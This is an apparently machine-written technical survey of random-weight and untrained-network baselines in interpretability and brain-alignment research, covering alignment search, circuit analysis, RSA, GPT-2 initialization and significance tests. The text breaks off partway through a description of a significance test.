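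*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, introduced distributed alignment search for variables that may be spread over many units. The method rotates the activation vector by multiplying it by a matrix *R*, swaps a fixed block of the rotated numbers, and rotates the result back with *R*⁻¹. It trains *R* to make as many swaps as possible succeed, while the network stays frozen. If the vector is large enough, the method might find a suitable rotation by luck. In Geiger's test on small random networks, interchange accuracy was near chance, but it rose to 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input.

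The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* replicates Geiger's main experiment with BERT and adds the randomization test that the original lacked. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the proposed algorithm had one variable for negation and another for the relation between two key words. The search used 256 of the 768 numbers in layer 9. Chance is 0.50.

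| Network and algorithm | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained network, best of three seeds | 0.95 |
| Classifier randomized | 0.95 |
| Layer 11 randomized as well | 0.68 |
| Layers 9 and 10 randomized as well | 0.55 |
| Whole network randomized | 0.34 |
| Trained network, shuffled answers | 0.51 |
| Trained network, meaningless variables | 0.50 |

The other two seeds gave 0.87 and 0.89 on the trained network. In a separate test with a fully random BERT, accuracy was 0.36 to 0.39, depending on block size. Distributed alignment search therefore passes the kind of test that Guided Backpropagation failed.

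A score of 0.34 is strangely far below chance, since a network that always gave the same answer should be right about half the time. The score may actually be F1 averaged over the two answers, in which case a constant answer would score 0.33. The random networks would then be failing because their output hardly changes, which is weaker evidence than if the search had failed on networks with varied outputs.

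In the row for the randomized classifier, the network's own F1 score on the task fell from 0.999 to 0.76, but interchange accuracy hardly changed. According to the blog post, this suggests that the causal structure lies in the representations and not in the classifier. But the rotation was trained again after the randomization, so it may have learned to compensate for the broken classifier.

### Alignment maps that fit random networks

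The rotation is a strong restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the task of naming the person who receives something. When the reversible network was flexible enough, interchange accuracy reached 100% on random models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task.

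This is possible because a random transformer gives different texts different vectors. A flexible map can therefore identify the text from the vector, compute the right answer itself, and insert activations that make the remaining layers output it. Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two inputs share a vector at any layer and that every layer has some activation leading to each output. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data. In one experiment, the learned map failed on names missing from its training examples, so a perfect score on familiar names may reflect memorization.

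In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly from the start of training, maps with one or two layers did so only later, and a rotation came close to a perfect score only after full training. The simplest map that works may therefore distinguish trained from random networks better than accuracy does, much as code length does for probes. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to conclude that the network stores the variable in a linear form, but say they cannot justify this formally. They also found that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that a rotation can also help solve the task.

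### Circuits with many explanations

A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole. Researchers often look for a circuit and then work out what its units compute. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this approach gives a single answer, using a network trained to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units, so it was small enough to test every possible circuit.

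They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as sets of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for units that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, because they propose different steps or put the same step in different places.

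Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These results show that a perfect circuit is weak evidence for a particular mechanism, even when the network has certainly learned the task. Because the networks were all trained, the results don't show how many circuits a random one would contain. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But anyone who claims to have found the algorithm that training produced has to rule out the alternatives.

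If a circuit search uses the correct answers to decide which weights to keep, it can build a working circuit out of random weights, as Huang and colleagues did with graph networks. Running the same search on untrained copies of a network would measure how much of a circuit's accuracy comes from the search. Méloux's group has since proposed a similar formal test.

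## Similarity to brains and between networks

Neuroscientists often compare neural networks with the brain and treat a close match as a sign that the two represent the world similarly. But untrained networks can also match brain recordings, and in a 2020 study, one matched them better than trained networks did. Trained networks match better in most later studies, but much of the match can come from simple properties of the pictures or text. The same problem affects claims that different trained networks converge on one representation.

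### Two measures of similarity

Most of these studies use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. One approach predicts each voxel's response from a network's activations for the same picture or word. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, use ridge regression for this. It chooses the weights β that minimize

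Σₜ (*y*ₜ − β·*x*ₜ)² + λ‖β‖²

Here *y*ₜ is the voxel's response at time *t*, *x*ₜ holds the network's activations, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out data.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fits no weights. For every pair of stimuli, it measures how different the network's two activation vectors are, usually as one minus their correlation, and does the same with the two brain responses. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of differences. Suppose the network's differences are 0.2 for dog and cat, 0.8 for cat and truck, and 0.9 for dog and truck, and the brain's are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Both lists rank the pairs in the same order, so the score is 1.

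Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, from how well the recordings agree with one another.

### How an untrained network can score well

Regression can benefit from having many activations to choose from. One layer of GPT-2 small has 768 activations, while a common set of brain recordings covers only 243 sentences. Even when researchers test on held-out sentences, a regression on hundreds of random features has a good chance of finding a useful combination, as the classifier in ROCKET does.

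Both measures can give a network a high score for reflecting simple properties of the stimuli. A high-contrast photograph produces strong responses in both the visual cortex and random filters. With text, an untrained transformer adds a different vector at each position, so its activations on the last word reveal the text's length. If brain responses rise through a sentence, or differ between long and short sentences, a regression can use this information to predict them. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) lists positional information, random features and the fitted regression among the things a random transformer already provides. It is less clear how much position and length contribute to published scores.

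### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, used RSA to compare networks with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), an area involved in recognizing objects. The IT recordings came from 15 adults who viewed 92 pictures. They tested the standard AlexNet and the variant used for DeepCluster, which has batch normalization and a fixed first step that removes colour and emphasizes edges.

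The untrained variant matched IT significantly better than the trained standard AlexNet in four of seven layers, with no significant difference in the other three. Training the variant made the match worse, whether or not the training used labels. But training the standard AlexNet improved its match in six of the seven layers. These opposite effects in two versions of the same architecture make it hard to draw a general conclusion about architecture and learning.

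Truzzi and Cusack thought the variant's edge filter could not explain the result, because an earlier study had found that an edge detector alone matched IT much less well than AlexNet did. But the filter might still help the random layers above it. None of the networks reached the noise ceiling. The significance tests measured variation between people, so they don't show how much the result would change with a new draw of random weights.

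Other comparisons found that training made networks more similar to brains. *Brain hierarchy score* tested 29 image networks on whether their early layers correspond to early visual areas and their late layers to later ones. The untrained versions showed less of this order overall. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* found that random weights fit recordings from the second visual area less well than trained weights did.

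The largest comparison is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which reduced every network's final representation to 50 dimensions. It used those dimensions to predict the activity of IT recording sites in two macaques that had viewed 22,248 pictures. It also tested whether the networks could predict which of three pictures a person would pick as the odd one out.

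| | Untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with IT activity | 0.162 | 0.355 |
| Odd-one-out accuracy (chance is 0.333) | 0.352 | 0.438 |

Every network was reduced to 50 dimensions, so the gap can't come from differences in the number of regression inputs. The difference of 0.193 is not exactly the gain from training, because the trained average covers 162 networks and the untrained average covers 79 architectures, each counted once. The reduction to 50 dimensions may also discard information that a regression on the full activations could use.

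### A lead that came from normalization

A more recent claim in favour of untrained networks concerns V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared a small network trained on 32-pixel pictures with an untrained one. On 32-pixel pictures, the trained network had an RSA score of 0.046 and the untrained network 0.045, but on 224-pixel pictures the untrained network scored higher. The trained network may have been at a disadvantage on the larger pictures because its filters had adapted to pictures a seventh as wide.

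*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) retested this lead and traced it to how researchers normalize the brain responses. Some voxels respond more than others to every picture, and RSA scores depend on whether researchers subtract this shared pattern. Suppose three voxels respond to one picture with (1, −1, 0) and to another with (−1, 1, 0), relative to their usual levels. The correlation between these patterns is −1. If the usual levels are (0, 0, 9) and researchers don't subtract them, the patterns become (1, −1, 9) and (−1, 1, 9), and their correlation is 0.93.

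When the shared pattern stays in, the differences between pictures mostly reflect how strongly each one activates the area, which in V1 depends on contrast. Activation strength accounts for even more of the differences between pictures in the untrained network than in the trained one, so the untrained network gets a higher RSA score. The table shows how much higher its score is in two collections of recordings, THINGS (three people) and the Natural Scenes Dataset (eight people).

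| Recordings and treatment | Untrained minus trained |
|---|---|
| THINGS, original normalization | +0.030 |
| THINGS, shared pattern subtracted | +0.005 |
| THINGS, no normalization | +0.100 |
| Natural Scenes, no normalization | +0.116 |
| Natural Scenes, no normalization, response strength removed | −0.009 |

Leutenegger had predicted that the untrained network's lead would appear in the Natural Scenes recordings without normalization. With that dataset's standard normalization, none of 28 versions of the analysis favoured the untrained network. With ridge regression, the trained network was ahead in both datasets, regardless of how much spatial detail the features kept.

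A baseline that measured only brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. Its most detailed version used 128 numbers per picture, compared with 2,048 for the networks. In the Natural Scenes recordings, the networks reached only 10% to 15% of a conservative estimate of the noise ceiling. So neither the trained nor the untrained networks were good models of V1, and their ranking is weak evidence about how V1 works.

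### Repeated words in language studies

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained language models predicted brain responses surprisingly well. Training improved the scores by about 50% on average, so the untrained models reached roughly two-thirds of the trained score. Pasquiou and colleagues point out that this study had at most nine participants per dataset, and that its models differed in size and training text as well as architecture.

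Pasquiou's group used brain recordings of 51 people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*, and trained its own models on shared collections of text. One model, GloVe, gives each word a single vector regardless of context. Untrained GloVe vectors are random, yet predictions from them had an average correlation of 0.063 with brain activity in the most responsive voxels. An untrained LSTM did equally well. Untrained four-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2 scored 0.007 and 0.016 lower than the LSTM, respectively.

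Random word vectors show when a word recurs, though they contain nothing about meaning or grammar. If "the" appears in both the fitting and test data, the regression can learn the typical brain response to "the" and predict it again. Untrained transformers give "the" a different vector in each context, which makes this harder and may explain their lower scores. Pasquiou and colleagues conclude that the untrained models mostly capture the similarity of brain responses to repeated words.

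Training raised the correlation by 0.015 for GloVe, 0.031 for the LSTM, 0.045 for GPT-2 and 0.044 for BERT. The tenth of voxels with the largest gains overlapped by only 18% with the tenth that untrained models predicted best. The areas of largest gain were more consistent across the LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT, where they overlapped by 75%. A brain map of a trained model's total score would therefore combine two largely separate patterns, while a map of the training gain would show only the areas where learning helped.

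*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) used recordings from electrodes inside the brains of seven patients watching films. Trained vision and language models systematically predicted the recordings better than copies with random weights. The researchers needed this result before looking for sites where the brain combines vision and language, since a model that takes in both might otherwise predict a site better only because of its architecture.

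### Three random draws

Parra's study, from November 2026, shows how a comparison with random weights can fail when it has too few random networks. Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, five each on English children's stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code, and used three copies with random weights as the control. The table shows correlations with brain responses, averaged over all 12 layers, and *p*-values corrected for the study's 12 main tests.

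| Recordings | Random | Code | Stories | *p*, stories against random | *p*, stories against code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243, reading (fMRI) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 | 0.145 | 0.0000002 |
| Tuckute2024, reading (fMRI) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 | 0.145 | 0.0008 |
| Blank2014, listening (fMRI) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.186 | 0.134 |
| Fedorenko2016, reading (electrodes) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 1 | 1 |

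On Pereira-243, the stories models beat the random ones by 0.057 and the code models by 0.053, but only the smaller difference was significant. The reason is the number of networks in each group. Parra used Welch's test, which estimates how much scores vary within each group and then allows for the uncertainty of those estimates through a number called the degrees of freedom:

(*a* + *b*)² / (*a*²/(*n*₁ − 1) + *b*²/(*n*₂ − 1))

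Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes, and *a* and *b* are each group's variance divided by its size. When nearly all the uncertainty comes from a group of three, the formula gives close to 2 degrees of freedom. On Pereira-243 it gave 2.3 for the comparison with random weights and 9.9 for the comparison with code. The test requires a much larger difference when there are so few degrees of freedom, because the three random networks might have been more alike than random networks usually are.

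The difference of 0.057 is about six times its standard error. With 2.3 degrees of freedom, that ratio gives *p* = 0.018, which rises to 0.145 after correction. The same ratio with 10 degrees of freedom would give a *p*-value of about 0.0001, which would still be significant after correction.

Comparing ranks would not have solved the problem. All five stories models scored higher than all three random ones on both Pereira-243 and Tuckute2024, the clearest possible result. But there are only 56 ways to choose which three of the eight networks rank lowest, so a two-sided test cannot give a *p*-value below 2/56, or 0.036. With ten random networks, the minimum would have been 0.0007.

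The failed tests therefore don't show that training on stories was useless. Before correction, the 95% interval for the gain on Pereira-243 ran from 0.022 to 0.092. Parra's finding that code training left scores near the random level is similarly uncertain, because the interval ran from a loss of 0.032 to a gain of 0.040. On Fedorenko2016, the stories models scored slightly lower, and the interval excluded gains above 0.009.

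Parra also tested whether the models trained on stories did better only because their training text contained the words used in the brain experiment. The Python files contained 98% of those words, yet the models trained on them scored near the random level. Parra then replaced every content word in the stories with a made-up one and trained new models. They scored 0.115, compared with 0.107 for models trained on the original stories. Exposure to the experiment's words therefore doesn't explain the advantage.

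### A confound or inborn structure

Some researchers take a high score from an untrained network as evidence about the brain. Schrimpf's group suggested that the human cortex may already have enough structure for children to learn language quickly. Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, compare a network's starting weights to brain structure shaped by evolution. However, their GPT-2 predicted nothing when all its weights were drawn from a normal distribution. In vision, *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites its authors' earlier finding that a random network can contain units that respond selectively to faces.

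An untrained network may instead score well because the measure is sensitive to simple properties of the stimuli. The conditional method that Hewitt and colleagues proposed for probes could separate this explanation from inborn structure by measuring what the network's activations add to a simple description of the stimuli, such as contrast or word identity. If they add nothing, the network's score doesn't support the idea of inborn structure. Researchers could also use pictures matched for contrast, or test on sentences that share no words with those used for fitting.

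The existing evidence favours the simpler explanation. In Leutenegger's study, brightness and contrast alone predicted V1 better than the untrained network did. In Pasquiou's study, random word vectors predicted brain activity as well as an untrained LSTM and better than untrained transformers. These results don't quite settle the question, because a network with a lower total score could still predict something the baseline misses.

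If the untrained network does add something, the case for inborn structure would be stronger when the result held for both regression and representational similarity analysis (RSA), and for many random draws of the weights. It would be stronger still if untrained networks matched the brains of newborn animals better than those of adults. Even then, the match would not show that the brain has the same architecture as the network, since quite different architectures can produce similar responses.

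### Whether networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that different models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Critics have since argued that common measures of similarity give higher scores to wider and deeper networks, and that correcting for this removes much of the apparent agreement.

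Untrained networks also resemble one another. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined 9,413 dimensions from 20 untrained ResNet-18 networks, each with different random weights. Some dimensions appeared in all 20. Because the networks were untrained, these shared dimensions must come from passing natural pictures through layers of random filters.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* measured how much of this agreement remains when trained networks are compared with untrained ones. The researchers matched each of a network's 50 dimensions with one from another network, based on how similarly the two dimensions ranked and weighted the pictures. They corrected the scores for chance and averaged them over all the other networks, so a score of 1 would mean that every dimension recurred exactly.

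| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Trained networks with one another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with one another | 0.223 |
| Untrained networks with trained ones | 0.047 |
| Main components of the pixels with trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise with trained networks | 0.030 |

The untrained networks agreed with one another slightly more than the trained ones did, so a score of 0.196 alone would not be evidence that learning made networks converge. The evidence is in the third row, where the agreement between untrained and trained networks was barely above that of noise. If the trained networks had agreed only because of their architectures and the pictures, the untrained networks should have agreed with them too.

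Trained networks that agreed more with other trained networks predicted IT activity better (*r* = 0.74), but among untrained networks the correlation was near zero (*r* = 0.06). For human judgments on the odd-one-out task, the correlation was nearly as strong among untrained networks (0.67) as among trained ones (0.76). Agreement with human judgments is therefore weaker evidence of learned convergence than agreement with IT.

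This supports a limited form of convergence, in which trained vision networks share some learned dimensions but differ in many others. The conclusion applies to the last layer before the output, where the researchers ran the untrained control. Trained networks agreed more in their early layers (0.377), but the researchers did not test untrained networks at that depth, so the figure could largely reflect the pictures and architectures rather than learning.

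Parra's language models show how misleading agreement can be without a control. Parra used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks arrange the same stimuli similarly, ignoring rotation and overall scale:

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

*X* and *Y* hold the two networks' activations, with one row per stimulus and each column centred on zero. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. In layers 5 to 12, models trained on stories from different random seeds had an average CKA of 0.90. Python and C models had a CKA of 0.50 with each other, lower than the 0.67 between two random networks, so training on different languages had apparently made the models less similar. Without the random networks for comparison, the 0.50 might look like partial convergence. The random figure comes from a single pair, and all the models were given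 English sentences, so CKA might be higher with code as the input.

Two networks can also agree closely when their activations use so few directions that they distinguish very little about the sentences. The machine-code models had a CKA of 0.86 with one another, almost as high as that of the stories models. Parra used the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along direction *i*, to estimate how many directions the activations used. The ratio equals 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions. It was only two or three for the machine-code models, compared with about 26 for the stories models and more than 60 for the random ones.

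## Choosing which weights to randomize and how

Two untrained copies of the same network can give different results if their weights are randomized differently. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini and colleagues used GPT-2's activations on the last word of each sentence to predict the brain responses of people reading 627 sentences. An untrained GPT-2 with its software library's default random weights predicted the responses well above chance (*p* < 0.0001). Another untrained copy, with all its weights drawn from one normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 0.02), scored about zero (*p* = 0.14).

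The choice of copy therefore changes how much of the trained network's score a researcher credits to training. Hosseini and colleagues ruled out two explanations for the difference, because activity still reached the upper layers of the second copy and changing the standard deviation had little effect. Following a signal through a random network helps to find a better explanation.

### How signals shrink with depth

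Take a plain ReLU network with 768 units per layer, no biases, and independent random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Each unit adds up 768 products of a weight and an input. The mean square of the sum is 768 × 0.02² = 0.307 times the mean square of the inputs. The ReLU sets the negative half of the results to zero, which halves this:

768 × 0.0004 / 2 = 0.154

Every layer multiplies the mean squared signal by this factor, so small changes in the weights matter a great deal after 12 layers.

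| Standard deviation of weights | Factor per layer | Factor after 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.154 | 0.0000000002 |
| 0.051 | 1.0 | About 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.84 | About 10 million |

When the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, a typical activation falls from 1 to about 0.00001. A standard deviation of 0.051, which is √(2/768), keeps activations stable. Kaiming initialization, a common rule for ReLU networks, also sets the standard deviation from the number of inputs. Code in the forum thread *Is there a standard way to reinit GPT2?* uses this rule to reset linear layers.

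Without biases, a network with small weights computes the same function as a well-scaled one but with smaller outputs, so shrinking does not by itself destroy information. But a probe that penalizes large weights may be unable to use such small activations, and rounding may erase the differences between them. If the network has biases much larger than the signal, the same units are active for every input, so the layer loses the nonlinearity that can make random features useful.

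A collapsed network is therefore too weak a null, since almost any working network would beat it. Suppose a well-scaled untrained encoder scores 79% on the restaurant reviews, a collapsed one scores 55%, and the trained encoder scores 84%. Training would appear to add 29 points if compared with the collapsed network, but only 5 if compared with the well-scaled one.

### Why one GPT-2 predicted nothing

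GPT-2 avoids this kind of collapse through residual connections and layer normalization. Residual connections preserve a block's input even if the block adds almost nothing to it. Layer normalization rescales what enters the block and then multiplies each number by a weight called a gain. How much the block adds therefore depends on its gains and other weights, not on the size of the incoming signal.

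GPT-2's usual initialization uses smaller weights for the matrices whose outputs are added to the signal, because repeated additions make the signal grow. According to the notes *Weight Initialization*, the standard deviation of these weights is 0.02 divided by √(2 × number of layers), or 0.0041 for 12 layers.

The gains probably explain the brain results. They normally start at 1, but in the copy that scored zero the researchers drew them from the same distribution as the other weights, so their typical size was 0.02. This made everything entering the attention and feedforward parts of a block about 50 times smaller. The matrices that produce these parts' outputs had larger weights than in the usual initialization, which partly compensated, but attention's output was still about 10 times smaller.

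For a 12-word sentence with roughly even attention, the first attention layer adds information from the whole sentence with a typical size of 0.018 in the library's version and 0.002 in the copy that failed. The last word's starting vector, which combines the word and its position, has a typical size of 0.028, so the activations of the copy that failed contain little information except about the last word and its position. In the library's version, sentences that share words or have similar lengths get similar activations, which a regression can use.

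An earlier control supports this account. *The Hidden Knowledge of Untrained Neural Language Models* (Ware, 2024) describes a test in which Schrimpf's group used random word vectors the same size as those of GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. These vectors did not vary with context and scored only 15% as high as the untrained GPT-2-XL.

This explanation is still an inference, and Ware's description of the failed copy counts against it. Ware says that only the copy's first block had new weights. If the other 11 blocks kept gains of 1, they could still have mixed in information from the rest of the sentence. Redrawing the gains in every block, and no other weights, would test the explanation directly.

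The untrained copy that failed on brain responses still did better than chance at predicting how long people took to read each word, as did the other untrained copy. Hosseini and colleagues doubted that these scores had much to do with how the models represented language, so they moved the reading-time results to a supplement.

### What each null keeps

The options differ in how much of the trained network they preserve.

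| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library initialization | Architecture and default weight scales | Everything learned | Training raised the score |
| Step-0 checkpoint | The exact weights this network started from | Everything training changed | Training changed this particular network |
| Re-randomization matched to trained mean and variance | Architecture and the scale of each trained matrix | Arrangement of the weights, and outliers | The score needs more than trained weight scales |
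| Weight shuffling | Every trained value in each matrix, including outliers | Arrangement of the weights | The arrangement produced the score |
| Random upper layers over trained embeddings | Learned word vectors | Learned processing of context | The upper layers learned something useful |
| One random block | All the other trained layers | What that block learned | That block contributes to the score |
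| Random rotation of activations | Distances, angles and linear decodability | The role of single units | Single units carry the property |
| Early checkpoint | What the network learned early | Later learning | The property needs long training |
| Training on noise or unrelated data | Changes that almost any training causes | Content of the real data | The content of the data mattered |

"Library initialization" can mean several things. Hugging Face documents a default standard deviation of 0.02 for GPT-2. OLMo-core, a library for training language models, sets the standard deviation for the final output matrix to 0.02 under some settings and 1/√width under others (*Source code for olmo_core.nn.transformer.init*). The second rule gives 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.016 at 4,096. Papers should therefore name the library, its version and the rule.

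A step-0 checkpoint avoids the ambiguity because it contains the weights from which the network was trained. Hosseini and colleagues trained some of their GPT-2 models from the starting weights of one library, GPT-NeoX, but used Hugging Face's starting weights for the untrained control. The difference between the trained and untrained scores therefore includes any effect of the different starting weights.

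Matching the trained variance rules out weight scale as an explanation. In *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026) show how much scale can matter. They compressed Llama 3.1-8B so that one matrix in a middle layer contained only 32 distinct values, then changed those values but kept their order. When the change increased the variance 55-fold, perplexity rose from 9.08 to 1,160. Restoring the original mean and variance brought it back to 9.09.

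Randomizing only part of a network can have little effect. Aizpurua and colleagues also replaced the 32 values with random draws that had about the same mean and variance, which scrambled their order. Perplexity rose only to 9.76 in Llama, but in the much smaller SmolLM2-135M it rose from 27.5 to 43.9. This was milder than full randomization because weights that had shared a value still shared one. If a network performs equally well after one block is randomized, that doesn't show that the network didn't need training, because the other blocks may compensate and residual connections carry information past the random block.

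Rotating the activations is useless as a control for a linear probe. If *R* is the rotation, *h* the activations and *w* the probe's weights, then (*Rw*)·(*Rh*) = *w*·*h*, so a probe can do exactly as well after the rotation as before. But a rotation would be a good control when searching for concepts in the signs of single dimensions. If the search found as many concepts after a random rotation, the original dimensions would have no special role.

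Testing an early checkpoint can refute some claims that can't be refuted by testing an untrained network. Hosseini and colleagues tested a GPT-2 at several points during its training on 9 billion tokens. After about 10 million and 100 million tokens, it predicted brain responses significantly less well than the fully trained model. After about 1 billion, the difference was no longer significant, so although training helped, most of it was unnecessary for this score.

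When a method directly trains the network to raise the score, training on meaningless targets is a stricter control than random weights. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained language models to make their activations resemble brain recordings. Models trained on shuffled or random targets instead reached 83% to 92% of the same alignment score. A researcher who compared only against random weights would have attributed that part of the score to the brain data too.

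### Artifacts that come from trained weights

Random weights are also the wrong control when training produces the artifact. Models that handle images and text turn an image into a series of vectors and process those vectors with the same layers they use for text. Researchers often treat similarity between the image and text activations as evidence that the model combines information from both.

*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) replaced the image vectors in 13 trained models with random noise of the same size. Accuracy on questions about the images fell by 38 to 50 points, but the median of one standard similarity score was higher with noise (0.83) than with the real images (0.71). The paper traced the high similarity to matrices in the trained layers that push all inputs towards a few shared directions.

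They also ran copies with random weights and concluded that the effect depends on trained weights, not on the architecture alone. A study with only that control might therefore have mistaken the trained models' high similarity for evidence that they had learned to combine images and text. Noise inputs expose this mistake because they remove the image but keep the trained weights.

An unrelated photograph is a useful addition because, unlike noise, it has the structure of a real image. When the photograph was unrelated, median similarity was 0.66, close to the score for the right image, but median accuracy was 36% instead of 85%.

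### Mistakes in building the control

Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit using averages stored during training. If a researcher randomizes the weights but keeps the stored averages, those averages no longer fit the activations. A newly built network usually stores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which leaves the activations unscaled, so its signal may shrink or grow as in the plain ReLU network. Researchers can fix both problems by running ordinary inputs through the random network to recompute the averages, without changing its weights.

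Trained word vectors can also remain by accident. The forum code that resets linear layers also resets normalization layers, but it has no step for word vectors. GPT-2's output layer shares its weights with the word vectors by default, but in a model without this sharing, such code would leave the trained word vectors in place. Keeping them can be deliberate, as in the ELMo comparison with random upper layers, but it tests a narrower claim. Comparing every weight matrix before and after randomization would show which ones did not change.

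The trained network and its control should produce vectors of the same length, as Wieting and Kiela recommend. If the lengths must differ, comparing random word vectors of each length can show how much the extra dimensions help, as in the test Ware describes.

Probe settings that suit only the trained network also bias the comparison. If the untrained activations are 10 times smaller, a probe needs weights 10 times larger to produce the same output, which makes a penalty on squared weights 100 times larger. Researchers should rescale each network's activations using that network's own mean and spread. They should also use validation data to choose the penalty, learning rate and layer separately for each network. Jeon and colleagues chose the layer this way.

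### Testing "layer 12 encodes syntax"

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a group fits a linear probe to layer 12 of a 12-layer language model. The probe predicts the grammatical relation between two words in a sentence with 76% accuracy, and the group wants to claim that layer 12 encodes syntax. To test this claim, the group can start with the control that is easiest to run, then use controls that keep more of the trained network's properties.

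| Network | Accuracy at layer 12 |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 76% |
| Library initialization | 45% |
| Re-randomized, with trained mean and variance | 47% |
| Trained word vectors, random layers above | 60% |
| Trained, with block 12 random | 73% |
| Trained on sentences with shuffled word order | 69% |

The group tested the library's random weights first because they need no training. If the untrained network had scored as well as the trained one, the probe would not have supported the claim, and the group could have stopped. The 31-point gap shows that training changed something the probe can use. Matching the mean and variance of the trained weights raises the untrained score by only 2 points, so poorly scaled weights explain little of the gap.

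Next, the group keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes the layers above them. This network scores 60%, so knowing the two words is often enough to name the relation, and training the upper layers adds 16 points.

The group then restores the other trained layers and randomizes only block 12, which lowers the probe's score by just 3 points. Most of what the probe uses at layer 12 therefore does not depend on what block 12 learned. Readers would be misled if they took the claim to mean that block 12 analyses the sentence.

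The null that takes the most compute requires a new training run. A network trained on sentences with shuffled words can learn which words occur together, but not how sentences order them. It scores 69% on normal sentences, so only 7 points of the original network's score depend on having trained on real word order. Even 7 points may be an overestimate, because normal sentences are unfamiliar to the network trained on shuffled ones.

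The group can claim that training on real sentences made grammatical relations up to 7 points easier to read at layer 12. The group would need a causal test to claim that the model uses this information.

### Random and shuffled weights in a study of rhyme

Researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. When they changed features at the line break before a line of verse, the model ended the line with a different word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested whether this holds for small open models, using features from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders.

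In one test, Gemma 2 2B had to supply the last word of a poem. Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added one for "around". Doing this at the final token of the prompt, just before the missing word, raised the probability of "around" from 0.00000005 to 0.48. The same intervention at the line breaks had no effect.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Random weights, three seeds | Probability rose at most 3.5 times |
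| Shuffled weights, three seeds | Probability rose at most 99 times |
| Trained weights, ten random features | Each feature raised its own top word most at the final token, but never above a probability of 0.000004 |

The first two controls show that the procedure does not produce a large effect in just any network. Shuffling is the stricter of the two because it keeps all the trained values in each matrix. But both controls reused the features found for the trained Gemma, and those features have no particular connection to the word "around" in a random network. A stricter test would train a new transcoder on the random network and search the transcoder for features that work there.

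Unlike the random weights, the random features can show that almost any feature in the trained network has its greatest effect at the final token, because that position directly determines the next word. So the position of the effect is not evidence about rhyme, although its size is.

Passing the weight controls also did not show that Gemma plans ahead. Jacopin replaced the model's activations at a line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, then let the model write the whole next line. The new line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement (*p* = 0.12).

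## Seeds, significance tests and the cost of the control

A random-weight baseline is a random sample. Jeon and colleagues found that two draws of the same untrained EEG model can differ by more than the gain from pretraining. Researchers therefore need several draws and a way to judge whether the trained network stands out from them. Repeating a probe on several draws usually takes little computing.

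### Testing a score against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from Méloux's group, describes a significance test for any method that produces a score:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record the score.
2. Draw *B* sets of random weights and run the same method on each resulting network.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.
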